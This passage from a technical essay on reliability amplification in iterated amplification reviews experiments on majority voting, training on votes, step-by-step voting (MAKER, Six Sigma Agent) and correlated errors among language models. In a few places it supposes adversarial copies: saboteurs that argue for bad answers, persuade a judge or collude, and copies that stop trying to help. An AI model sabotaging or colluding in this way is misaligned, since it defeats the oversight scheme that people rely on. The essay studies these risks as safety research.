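| Finding the distance between two points in a network | 24,000 |

Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need many more than 24,000 queries. At five minutes each, 24,000 queries would take one person 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work. A large developer could afford that, but a small one might not be able to afford ten or a hundred times as many.

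In the experiments, the model was always less accurate than the amplified system it imitated. The amplified system was slightly less accurate at each level of difficulty than the model was at the level below, because it needed several correct answers from the model to produce one of its own. For example, to apply a permutation 32 times, it used the model to apply the permutation 16 times, then 16 more times to the result. Accuracy therefore fell a little during both imitation and amplification, as the argument about multiplying errors predicts. In these tasks it recovered with further training, because the model eventually learned the easier levels almost perfectly.

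The procedure had some protection against errors. The amplified system used an average of recent versions of the model instead of the latest one, which early tests suggested made training more stable. When replies were inconsistent or inconclusive, the program returned a question mark instead of a guess. To find the first step of a route through a network, it got two candidates, checked that each was next to the starting point, and used another query to find which was closer to the goal. Such checks take little computation when a program can look up whether two points are connected, but they have no obvious equivalent for economic policy.

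A later independent project, funded by Christiano, added deliberate overseer failures to the code from these experiments. In a tiny version with easy tasks, the trained model became more reliable than the overseer it imitated, probably because random mistakes have no pattern for a model to learn, so even imitation can filter some of them out. The project's author warned that the experiments yielded few insights, and the project ended before reporting its planned comparison with reinforcement learning.

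### Training a model on its own votes

Larger experiments became possible once language models could sometimes solve mathematics problems. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each problem 64 times and took the most common answer as the label. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on 32 of those answers, with a reward of 1 for matching the label and 0 otherwise. They never showed the model the correct answers. This is close to distilling a vote, except that the answers are produced without discussion and the model producing them improves during training.

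For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters, accuracy with a single answer changed as follows:

| Test | Before | After | Errors divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 12.9% | 40.2% | 1.5 |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 35.6% | 68.1% | 2.0 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 46.7% | 83.4% | 3.2 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29.1% | 27.7% | 0.98 |

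Zuo and colleagues report that single answers from the trained models became more accurate than the original models' 64-way votes, so the extra calls were needed only during training. Training on the AIME problems took 80 episodes. If each episode is one pass through the problems, the model answered each problem 5,120 times, enough for 80 separate 64-way votes. The training therefore saves calls only if the model goes on to answer many other questions, and the improvement did carry over to tests that the model hadn't trained on.

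Reducing errors by a factor of 1.5 to 3.2 is useful for mathematics but small for reliability amplification, which would have to reduce them enough to meet the condition for net progress. These reductions also reflect both reliability and capability, since a model can get a problem wrong through bad luck or because it doesn't know how to solve it.

Training on votes makes a model more reliable on problems where its most common answer is right and less reliable on the others. Suppose that on each of 80 problems a model gives the right answer 60% of the time, and on each of another 20 it gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If training fully reinforces the more common answer, overall accuracy rises from 56% to 80%, but the model now gets those 20 problems wrong every time. It also no longer gives the varied answers that could have signalled a possible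 error, or the right answers that a good checker could have picked out.

Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, looked for this effect by following individual problems through training. Across three small models and two sets of mathematics problems, 44.5% of problems were ones the model could already solve reliably. Only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved, while accuracy fell on 21.6%. The results on MATH-500 varied greatly between models:

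| Model | Newly solved | Accuracy fell | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.2% | 53.8% | 43.9% → 52.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.6% | 13.8% | 77.2% → 81.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.4% | 0.8% | 52.9% → 89.1% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that the gains from this kind of training are largely an illusion of learning. For reliability amplification, though, the result in the last row is close to the goal. Qwen3-4B learned almost nothing new, but after training it gave in one call the answers it had previously reached only some of the time.

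The Llama result is more worrying, because a rise in average accuracy hid losses on more than half the problems. Many of these losses must have been partial, since the final average accuracy (52.1%) is higher than the share of problems that didn't get worse (46.2%). But problems that deteriorated rarely recovered. On those that ended up worse or were always wrong, the right answer received about 58% of the votes early in training and almost none in the final third.

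However, the winning answer to a problem often changed from one step to the next before the model settled on a wrong one. Lin and colleagues used this warning sign to reduce the reward on unstable problems, give a small reward to answers with at least a quarter of the votes, and often skip problems that had been disputed but no longer were. With these changes, the Llama model's accuracy fell on 28.0% of problems, down from 60.2%.

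Other methods use more than a count of votes. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that choosing a single winning label discards the information in the minority answers, although the majority may reflect a systematic bias on hard problems. *CoRE* (2026) starts from the vote counts but can favour a smaller group of answers if they are coherent and confident. This may recover a correct minority answer, but wrong answers can also be coherent and confident. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks answers with an external tool, so a popular wrong answer can lose its reward. This is a stronger remedy because the tool doesn't share the model's biases, but it works only where a suitable tool exists.

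Better training material can also matter more than voting. *Learning on the Job* (2025) compared training on votes with training on tasks selected for their relevance to the test. For Qwen3-8B, the selected tasks gave better results on most tests, and training on those tasks first and then on votes gave the best results on all the mathematics tests. This suggests that voting works better for consolidating what a model can do than as its main source of instruction.

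### Training on the results of a discussion

Christiano's scheme has the copies discuss their answers before they vote, and some recent work also trains on discussions. In *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's reasoning and revise their answers over several rounds. The method then sorts the copies' reasoning by whether it supports the majority answer. A single model can learn by imitating the supporting reasoning or by being rewarded for agreeing with the majority. The trained model can then take part in new discussions, so the process repeats as iterated amplification does, but without dividing questions into parts.

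Discussion between teacher models multiplies the calls during training but not when the trained model is used. *MAD-OPD* (2026) trains a small model with two larger ones as teachers. Both respond to the student's partial answer, then each reads the other's response and revises its own, which makes four teacher responses instead of one. In tests with zero to three rounds of discussion, two rounds worked best.

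*AgentArk* (2026) also distils discussions into one model, but it keeps only lines of reasoning that end in the known correct answer. This filter makes persuasive wrong arguments much less likely to get into the training data. Iterated amplification is meant for questions without an answer key, so success with the filter is little evidence that a group could succeed without it.

In iterated amplification, the group also has to train a model more capable than its members. *EnsemW2S* (2025) tests something similar by combining the outputs of several weak models one word fragment at a time and using the result to train a stronger model. The strong model improved on both familiar and new kinds of data. However, the weak models had been trained on human-labelled data to give correct answers. None of these training experiments includes a copy that deliberately argues for a bad answer, a failure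 that Christiano's definition of reliability allows for.

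## Experiments that vote on every small step

A developer can also leave the redundancy in the finished system, which then uses extra computation on every task. If mistakes carry forward, it is best to vote after each small step, before an error can spoil later steps. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues tested this on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a stopover, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, and 20 disks need 1,048,575.

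Language models do badly at long versions of this puzzle when they have to write out the whole solution. Cognizant, the IT company whose laboratory led the work, reports in *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) that leading reasoning models failed completely beyond about eight disks, which take only 255 moves. The laboratory's system, MAKER, solved the 20-disk puzzle without a wrong move.

### One move per call

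MAKER has its model choose one move per call. The prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current position and a two-sentence strategy. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move didn't involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it where it is. The model replies with a move and the resulting position, and the next call starts from there.

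The model was GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length before answering. It had no tools. Apart from a few unusually long replies, about 1 in 1,000 of its replies was wrong. At each step, MAKER collected replies until one answer led every other by three votes. It discarded any reply that broke the required format or ran past 750 tokens (word fragments).

Nearly all the steps needed only the minimum of three votes, so the run took a little over 3.1 million calls. Even the shortest replies had about 256 tokens, so the total output was 800 million tokens or more. Meyerson and colleagues chose the model by estimating what the whole task would cost with each candidate. Of the commercial models they tested, o3-mini made the fewest errors and GPT-4.1 nano had the lowest price per token, but GPT-4.1 mini was by far the cheapest for the whole task and saved thousands of dollars.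 They calculate that a more expensive reasoning model would have cost more even if it never made a mistake and needed only one call per step. So redundancy doesn't have to make a system less competitive if several copies of a cheap model can replace one expensive model.

One successful run is weak evidence of how often such runs would fail. The votes are more informative, because after the third vote the number of undecided steps fell exponentially, as expected if errors are mostly independent. A simpler rule, under which the first answer to get three votes wins, would also have solved the puzzle.

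### Why a small lead is enough

Suppose each copy gives the right answer with probability *p*, and all the wrong copies give the same wrong answer. Voting stops when one answer is *k* votes ahead. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins, and turn every right vote into a wrong one and every wrong vote into a right one. This gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins. The original has *k* more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image. Every winning sequence has a mirror image of this kind, so the right answer wins with probability

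1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

Each vote moves the right answer ahead by 2*p* − 1 on average, so a lead of *k* takes about *k*/(2*p* − 1) votes.

With *p* = 0.99 and a lead of 4, a step goes wrong about once in 96 million times, so a task of a million steps fails about 1% of the time. It uses roughly 4.1 calls per step. With a lead of 3, the task would fail 64% of the time, and with a lead of 5, only 0.01%. A fixed majority vote would need nine votes on every step to do about as well as a lead of 4, or about five on average if it stopped once five copies agreed.

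The table gives the smallest lead that keeps the failure rate of a million-step task at about 1% or less.

| Error rate of one call | Lead needed | Calls per step | Chance that the task fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 | 3.0 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 4 | 4.1 | 1.0% |
| 10% | 9 | 11 | 0.3% |
| 40% | 46 | 230 | 0.8% |

As with fixed majority votes, longer tasks need little extra voting per step. When copies are right 99% of the time, requiring the winning answer to lead by one more vote divides a step's failure rate by 99, so a task 99 times as long can be done about as reliably. For a task of *s* steps, the required lead therefore grows as ln *s*, and the total number of votes grows as *s* ln *s*. If the system requests all of a step's votes at the same time, the running time grows only in proportion to *s*.

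Costs rise much faster if each call has to make many moves. A call that makes *m* moves gets them all right with probability *p*ᵐ, and two replies count as the same answer only if they match exactly. If *c* is the cost of producing one move, the total is about

*csk* / (*p*ᵐ⁻¹(2*p* − 1))

The cost grows exponentially with *m*, the number of moves requested per call. At *p* = 0.99 and a given lead, asking for 100 moves per call multiplies the cost by 2.7, and asking for 1,000 multiplies it by about 23,000.

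However, asking for ten moves per call adds only 9%. The formula also leaves out the instructions the model must reread on every call. If reading them costs as much as producing several moves, calls that each make a few moves could be cheaper than calls that make one. Meyerson and colleagues keep calls short partly because models become less reliable as their earlier output accumulates.

### When copies make the same mistake

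These formulas assume that the copies err independently. Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps and found no step that it got wrong both times. If errors were independent, the first two votes in the full run should both have been wrong on one or two steps at most. The actual number was much higher when the system accepted long replies and tried to repair badly formatted ones.

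Discarding those replies removed some of the double errors. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, but they were too rare to have much effect on the average error rate. One of them treated disk 2 as movable even though disk 1 was on top of it. It then counted three legal moves, although under its instructions there should have been only one, and kept returning to the contradiction until it reached the 2,048-token limit. Such confusion tends to affect several copies on the same step, so the filter matters more for shared errors than for ordinary ones. The filter also requires few extra calls. If a fraction *v* of replies pass, the number of calls rises by a factor of 1/*v*.

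The filter missed some errors. Step 10,241 took 18 votes to settle, far more than any other. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and one peg's list started with 14 and ended with 2. Some copies of the model read the list from the wrong end, so they treated disk 14 as the top one and moved disk 13 onto it. But they wrote down the new position differently, so MAKER counted their replies as two different answers. If it had compared only the moves, these wrong votes would have counted toward the same answer. The right answer still won, and its lead kept growing when Meyerson and colleagues drew more samples.

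A single step on which the copies did slightly worse could have ruined the run. If copies got one step right only 40% of the time and otherwise all gave the same wrong answer, the wrong answer would be the first to lead by three votes 77% of the time, and requiring a larger lead would make this more likely. A test on 10,000 random steps would have a 99% chance of missing a single bad step among a million. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt from one vote to the next, so that a particular wording can't mislead every copy. Christiano proposed random wording for much the same reason.

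Errors on this puzzle seem to be mostly random. In *A model of errors in transformers* (2026), models had to list the first moves for ten disks with scrambled labels, which ruled out memorised solutions. The models received an explicit method, and their accuracy fell on longer lists in a way that fitted a build-up of small random errors rather than a collapse in reasoning. Errors may be less random in less tidy work. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026), a study of agents on long tasks in several domains, reports that they often fail in "systematic yet non-obvious ways".

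### How much of Christiano's problem the puzzle contains

If a copy errs one time in 1,000, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the error rate to about one in a billion. That is a millionfold improvement for three calls, far better than the roughly constant factor Christiano expected from deliberation. MAKER can do this because every step has exactly one right answer, so copies that answer correctly give the same answer without discussion.

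The puzzle also makes it easy to share a plan. The position and the two-sentence strategy contain everything a copy needs to continue, so any copy can take over at any time. Christiano's scheme needs a consensus state to do the same for open-ended work. Meyerson and colleagues wrote the puzzle's plan themselves and say they tested execution, not insight. Cognizant describes planning and generating ideas as the next step.

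None of the copies was adversarial, but MAKER could probably withstand a few saboteurs. The formula already assumes the worst case for voting, in which all the wrong copies vote for the same wrong answer. Saboteurs also can't persuade the other copies, because MAKER passes on only the winning move and position, and a program checks that the position lists each of the 20 disks exactly once. These measures protect against random failures but not against attacks through the position itself, since every copy working on a step sees the same one.

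Meyerson and colleagues think that giving each copy such a narrow task would also make real systems easier to audit and make it harder for copies to collude. That depends on whether the work can be divided so finely, and they leave open whether all important problems can be.

They did run a small experiment in which the system had to find its own way of dividing the problem. Given two large numbers to multiply, several copies of a model each propose a way to split the problem into two simpler ones and a rule for combining the results. Other copies vote on the proposals, and the process repeats on the smaller problems. Copies then propose answers, and others vote on those too. With enough votes, the system solved every five-digit multiplication in the test and 95% of the six-digit ones, well above what a single copy achieved.

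This is closer to reliability amplification, because the copies have to recognise a good plan that another copy wrote. It also takes many calls, at least 752 for one multiplication if the system divides the problem through five levels and requires three votes for each decision. The copies were judging methods for a school exercise with a checkable answer, on which a bad plan is fairly easy to spot.

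Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik see MAKER as a practical parallel to their theory of agents that check one another's claims, but say the resemblance is only structural. MAKER relies on repeated sampling, while the checks in their theory settle a claim with certainty.

### The Six Sigma Agent

Office work is a more realistic test than a puzzle and usually involves more than one kind of step. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the AI company Lyzr built for jobs such as checking an invoice against a contract. The system divides a job into about six to eight actions and gets five answers for each, using small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A program groups answers with similar meanings, so "$5M" and "5 million" count as the same vote. If no group is large enough, the system asks for more answers, up to 13 in total.

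Patel and colleagues claim that this turns models with a 5% error rate into a system that makes 3.4 errors per million actions, a quality standard manufacturers call Six Sigma. But in their appendix they calculate the error rates from the formula for independent votes, so these are predictions and not counts of errors in the three business uses they describe.

The predictions also have problems. For 13 independent votes, the formula gives about 1 error per million, not 3.4, which is the Six Sigma target. More importantly, the system usually stops after five votes. Its published rule accepts any answer with at least 60% of the votes, so three matching wrong answers out of five are enough. At a 5% error rate, three or more of the five copies are wrong about 1,160 times per million, and if the wrong copies agree, the system collects no more votes. In some of the paper's examples, the system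 does collect more votes after a 3–2 split, but four or more of the five copies would still be wrong about 30 times per million.

The independence assumption does the most damage. To allow for shared errors, Patel and colleagues give the formula

*ρp* + (1 − *ρ*)*P*

where *p* is the error rate of one copy, *P* is the error rate of the vote if the copies are independent, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. In effect, the formula treats a fraction *ρ* of actions as cases where all the copies succeed or fail together. They report a correlation of about 0.08 between models from different companies. With *p* at 5%, the first term alone is 0.4%, or 4,000 errors per million, and no number of extra votes can reduce it. They nevertheless conclude that the system could tolerate a correlation of 0.99. By their own formula, 13 votes meet the target only if the correlation is below about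 0.00005.

The claimed savings warrant similar caution. Patel and colleagues say that five calls to a model with one-fifth the price cost less than one call to the expensive model, but the two would cost the same.

Patel and colleagues acknowledge that voting can't correct a bias that all the models share, and that their system is less suitable for tasks without an objectively correct answer. One of their examples suggests that close votes on such tasks can help developers choose which cases a person should review, even if the votes don't settle the question. Five copies rated a security problem that a customer had reported, and they split 3–2 between "critical" and "high". Four more copies brought the vote to 6–3 for "critical", but because the copies had disagreed, the company also had a person review the case.

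### Tasks without a known plan

Voting on every step is hardest when nobody knows the steps in advance. Agents researching the same question on the web, for example, will each take different steps. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Lee, Yen and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets each of eight agents finish its research and compares ways of combining the results.

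They tested a majority vote on the final answers, a rule that picks the answer whose agent reported the most confidence, and an additional agent that acts as a judge. This judge starts with all eight answers and can search the records of the runs to check the evidence for each. On 150 questions from BrowseComp, a test that requires persistent web searching, the shares of correct answers were as follows:

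| Model | One run | Majority of eight | Most confident of eight | Judge with eight runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 27.4% | 32.7% | 51.3% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 40.3% | 47.3% | 58.7% | 62.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.2% | 60.7% | 70.7% | 71.3% |

For GLM-4.7-Flash, at least one of the eight runs found the right answer 59% of the time, but that answer often lost the majority vote. The judge chose the right answer in most of the cases where the vote missed it. It sometimes did only slightly better than the most confident run, and for MiniMax-M2.5 the difference was one question.

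On three other tests, agents had to find a complete set of answers or write a long report, and Lee and colleagues think voting can't be applied to these tasks. The judge still helped because it could combine useful parts of different runs. On difficult medical questions, it raised GLM-4.7-Flash's score for written answers from 8.7 to 28.0.

The judge added only 5.7% to the cost of the eight runs, so a question cost about eight and a half times as much as with one agent, and the error rate on BrowseComp fell by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7. MAKER achieved its millionfold reduction with three calls per step. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because many BrowseComp failures come from questions that are too hard for the model rather than from bad luck. But the gap suggests that MAKER gains a lot from having a known plan and one right answer at each step.

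A single judge also brings back the problem that the part announcing the result may be faulty. Lee and colleagues found that using MiniMax-M2.5 to judge runs by the weaker GLM-4.7-Flash generally improved the results, so the group's performance depends partly on the judge's ability. If the agents and the judge are copies of the same model, they may find the same false evidence convincing. A judge that reads the agents' reasoning also gives a saboteur a chance to persuade it, which MAKER's bare list of moves does not. Lee and colleagues did not include any agents that tried to mislead the judge.

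## Measurements of shared errors among voting models

When agents misread the same evidence in the same way, they can outvote a correct answer, no matter how many agents vote. How much voting helps therefore depends on both how often each agent fails and how often agents fail together.

### The errors that voting leaves behind

The simplest model of shared errors supposes that every copy gives the same wrong answer on a fraction *q* of questions, and that the copies err independently on the rest. The majority is then wrong with probability

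*q* + (1 − *q*)*P*

where *P* is the error rate of a vote among independent copies. More votes shrink *P* towards zero but don't change *q*. Suppose a copy is wrong 1% of the time and one in ten of its errors is shared, so that *q* is 0.1%. Three votes bring the error rate down to about 0.12%, and no number of votes can bring it below 0.1%.

That is a tenfold improvement, but it does little for the tree of 1,111 calls, in which any wrong answer spoils the result:

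| Votes per question | Tree fails if no errors are shared | Tree fails if one error in ten is shared |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28% | 75% |
| 5 | 1.1% | 67% |
| 7 | 0.04% | 67% |

For the tree to fail only 1% of the time, *q* would have to be about nine in a million, which means only about one error in 1,100 could be shared. To be 95% confident that the rate was this low, a developer would have to run about 330,000 test questions without seeing a shared failure.

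Shared errors also limit R, the factor by which a reliability step divides the error rate. If a fraction *s* of errors is shared, R can't exceed 1/*s*. In the earlier worked example, R had to be about 3.2 to break even, so at most 31% of errors could be shared. A second reliability step wouldn't help much, because the first has already removed most of the errors that voting can remove. Each capability step still multiplies all failures, including the shared ones.

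Voting can fail even when the copies don't all fail at once. *Odds Law* (2026) proves a more general result for questions with two possible answers, where a factor the copies share determines each copy's chance of being right. With enough votes, the majority is wrong on exactly the questions where that chance is below one half.

### How strongly models' errors correlate

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured shared errors among 28 language models. The models approved or rejected factual claims, solutions to mathematics problems, short programs, and answers to questions that invite popular misconceptions. In Li and Hai's model, each copy has a hidden score for each item:

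*Z*ᵢ = √*ρ* *W* + √(1 − *ρ*) *ε*ᵢ

*W* is a random influence common to all the copies, *ε*ᵢ is one that affects only copy *i*, and the copy approves the item if its score falls below a cutoff. The latent correlation *ρ* is 0 if the copies err independently and 1 if they always vote alike. Adding voters averages out the separate influences but leaves *W* untouched, so the majority's error rate approaches

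Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*) / √*ρ*)

where *p* is the accuracy of one copy and Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the same limit separately.

Li and Hai found an average correlation of about 0.6 between models from different families, counting only open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. At that correlation, if each agent is wrong 20% of the time, a vote among an unlimited number of them would still be wrong about 14% of the time. Excluding the most extreme tenth of model pairs, correlations ranged from 0.24 to 0.85, and the formula implies that voting would leave between 21% and 90% of a single agent's errors.

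The gains in actual votes were similarly small. Using 25 different models instead of three takes more than eight times as many calls. This reduced the combined loss from wrong approvals and wrong rejections by 21% for factual claims, 13% for programs and 11% for misconceptions, but increased it by 3% for mathematics.

Repeated votes from one model helped even less. Their median correlation was about 1, and a vote of three was hardly better than a single answer. Similarly, in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), where models vote on behalf of individual people, Claude cast the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of people, and five runs represented the worst-served group no better than one run did. By contrast, two MAKER runs over 10,000 steps of the Towers of Hanoi never erred on the same step. The puzzle has an explicit procedure, so most mistakes are slips in carrying it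 out. A model that judges whether a claim is true may have a settled wrong belief that it repeats when asked again.

Correlations between pairs of models can still understate the problem for a large group. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of all questions, and every pair is wrong together on a quarter of all questions. A majority vote would fail 25% of the time if all three were wrong on a quarter of the questions and exactly one was wrong on each of the rest. But the same figures also allow a failure rate of 75%, which happens if exactly two models are wrong on each of three-quarters of the questions and none are wrong on the rest.

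Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, therefore counted the questions that every model in a group got wrong. Neither voting nor any other method that picks one of the models' answers can get these right. All 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A calculation like Li and Hai's, fitted to the pairwise correlations, predicted only 2.1%. The count is small, and a mistake in the answer key would look like a shared failure. But Chen found a similar excess on hard programming problems, where all 18 models failed on the same 5 of 63.

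The format of the questions greatly affected how often all the models failed together. On multiple-choice science questions, 52 models never all failed on the same question, probably because at least one model in a large group will guess correctly. When Chen removed the options from 79 of the questions, every model failed on 10 of them. Multiple-choice tests may therefore make voting look safer than it would be for the open-ended questions in an amplification tree.

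The formula could be far too optimistic for very accurate agents. For copies that are right 99% of the time and have a correlation of 0.24, it predicts that a vote among unlimited copies would fail on about one question in a million. If 0.1% of questions mislead every copy, the true failure rate is about a thousand times higher.

### Three models settling bets

Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, tested voting among models as a way to settle prediction markets, a job people are currently paid to do. Traders in these markets bet on events, and someone has to decide afterwards whether each event happened. Kota gave 1,189 such questions, with the same search results, to models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta.

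The best single model was right 82.4% of the time. A vote weighted by the models' stated confidence reached 83.4%, while a plain majority vote gained about half a percentage point over the best model. If the errors had been independent, voting would have gained about 9 points. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69. These are ordinary correlations, based on whether each model's answers were right or wrong, and would be higher on Li and Hai's scale.

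Some errors came from the search results. One question asked whether the actor Glen Powell would host *Saturday Night Live* that season. All three models answered no because none of the ten sources mentioned him, but he did host. Other errors came from shared reasoning. On a question about a law cutting Medicaid, the sources implied that the cuts would be large enough, but all three models answered no because no source confirmed that the bill had become law. Better searches might fix the first kind of error, but probably not the second.

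Kota also let the models read one another's reasoning and vote again, and this version was right only 76.1% of the time. The discussion changed only 88 answers, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, so most of the gap must have existed before the models saw each other's reasoning. These counts don't support Kota's explanation that persuasive wrong arguments lowered the accuracy. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that deliberation does harm, and it provides no evidence that deliberation helps.

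### When unanimous votes deserve a check

If their errors had been independent, Kota's three models would all have been wrong on about 7 questions. They were all wrong on 114, more than half of the majority's 203 errors. Unanimous votes were still right more often than split votes, 88% of the time compared with 58%, but with independent errors they would have been right about 99% of the time.

Unanimity can even be a worse sign than a near-unanimous vote. Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, work through an example with nine simulated voters. Each is normally wrong 20% of the time, but in one case out of ten, some shared fault, such as a misleading document, makes each wrong 90% of the time. The possible votes then divide as follows:

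| Vote | Share of cases | Chance that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 5–4 | 7.5% | 21% |
| 6–3 | 16.5% | 4% |
| 7–2 | 28.9% | 6% |
| 8–1 | 31.1% | 12% |
| 9–0 | 16.0% | 24% |

Nine voters who are each right 80% of the time will usually include a dissenter, so a unanimous vote makes a shared fault more likely. If their errors were fully independent, a unanimous vote would be wrong only about once in 260,000 times. Li and Hai show that, in their model, more agreement can likewise be a reason for less confidence when errors on bad proposals are more strongly correlated than errors on good ones. This is a possible danger for reliability amplification, because an argument that corrupts every copy would produce this kind of agreement.

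As a remedy, Krishnamaneni and Kurni propose selective verification, in which a more reliable checker decides only the cases where a check is expected to remove the most errors. In the example, the checker is wrong 2% of the time, and the vote without checks is wrong in 11.75% of cases. Checking 24% of cases, starting with the unanimous ones, reduces the vote's error rate to 6.73%. Checking the same number of cases but choosing the closest votes reduces it only to 9.98%, which is worse than choosing cases at random (9.41%). Adding an unlimited number of votes instead of checks would still leave an error rate of 10%.

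The saving from selective verification depends on how many calls each check takes. If a check takes 20 calls, 100 cases need 900 calls for votes and about 480 for checks, or 1,380 in total. Random checks would need about 1,930 calls to reach the same error rate. A developer could also skip the voting and send all 100 cases to the checker, which would take 2,000 calls and leave only 2% of answers wrong. Selective verification takes 31% fewer calls than checking every case, but leaves more than three times as many errors.

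Which votes to check first also depends on how severe the shared fault is. If the fault makes each voter wrong 80% of the time instead of 90%, it is better to check the closest votes first. If the checker is always wrong when the fault occurs, checking every case produces slightly more errors than checking none.

These are calculations about simulated votes. In Kota's data, split votes were the best to check, since 42% of them were wrong. Unanimous votes with below-median confidence came next, with 25% wrong. If people judged both groups, along with the few confident split votes, the system would settle the remaining 47% of questions by itself with 97.9% accuracy. People would have to judge 53% of the questions, which is a lot for a scheme meant to save human time.

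Developers can also change how many approvals a proposal needs without extra calls. A stricter rule makes sense when approving a bad proposal is much worse than rejecting a good one. Li and Hai reduced the average loss from errors by about 16% by choosing the rule to suit the measured correlations and how harmful each kind of error was, although most of the reduction came from considering the harm. Even requiring unanimity offers limited protection when copies share errors. If five copies each approve a bad plan 25% of the time, they will all approve it about once in 1,000 times if their errors are independent, but one time in four if they always vote alike.

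### Whether better models make the same mistakes

If models' errors become more alike as they improve, voting will help less just as the models become capable enough to be dangerous. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports a strong link between models' capability and the similarity of their mistakes, after correcting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also finds that accurate models are more likely to choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. One reason may be that good models no longer make silly mistakes, so the errors they still make are the wrong answers closest to being right.

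Neither result shows that similarity will keep rising. *The One-Word Census* (2026) followed 58 models from six companies through successive releases and found that their choices of one-word answers became less distinctive. But when the comparison separated small models from large ones, the trend was too weak to distinguish from chance. The study also measured preferences, which have no right answer, so it provides little evidence about errors.

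*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects to the idea of "excess" agreement, because the amount depends on how one defines independence and which models and questions one includes. Two models may agree on a wrong answer just because the question is hard. The objection matters for deciding whether companies are training models too much alike, but it matters little for voting, because a vote fails when the models agree on a wrong answer, whatever the reason.

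A group of models can also become more reliable as its members' errors become more similar. Suppose one model errs 20% of the time and shares a quarter of its errors with its copies, while its successor errs 4% of the time and shares half of them. The lowest error rate that voting can reach falls from 5% to 2%. But voting can reduce the first model's error rate by at most a factor of four, and the second's by at most a factor of two. Voting therefore helps the more reliable model less, whereas in Christiano's ideal case it helps more as agents become more reliable. The measurements concern ordinary mistakes, though, and copies that have stopped trying to help might share more or fewer of their failures.

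### What makes errors less alike

Using different models can reduce shared errors without extra calls. Chen compared three answers from one model with single answers from three different models of similar accuracy. The mixed group did 2.7 percentage points better on average. Its members' errors had a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.80 for repeated answers from one model.

For a vote to help, the models have to be about equally good. When Chen formed every possible group of three from 15 models of mixed quality, the vote on the harder test was on average 10 points less accurate than the best member alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was also less accurate than the best model, at 84.3% compared with 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87%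 of the time.

Models from different companies can still make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, since a surprising event makes nearly every forecaster wrong in the same direction. On Li and Hai's tasks, models from the same family were not clearly more alike than models from different families.

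Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, look for a better predictor of shared errors than which company made the models. They compress text from two models separately and together, and treat the pair as similar if compressing them together saves a lot of space. Among 38 models, the least similar pairs scored 0.086 on a measure of shared wrong answers, compared with 0.167 for the most similar pairs. Differences in the texts' meaning had almost no relationship with shared wrong answers. The method needs up to 5,000 answers from each model, collected once, and doesn't require knowing the right answers. It shows which existing models to combine, but not how to make a new model different from them.

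For models that answer questions about images, *Hidden Clones* (2026) proposes that each family of closely related models cast one vote, instead of each model casting its own. If *n* related models have a correlation of *ρ*, they count for about *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent votes, so eight models with a correlation of 0.9 are worth little more than one vote. Voting by family stops related models from outvoting the rest and requires no extra model calls, but it has no advantage when all the families are the same size.

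Using different models as voters is more expensive in iterated amplification than these comparisons suggest. The copies come from the developer's own latest model, so three different voters might require three training runs in every round. If the voters differed in ability and the most capable one failed, it could also mislead the others more easily.

Giving each copy a different wording of the question, as Christiano proposed, would take less compute, since one or two calls can produce the variants. But it should do little to correct a wrong belief that persists however the question is worded, as the errors on Colombian law seem to.

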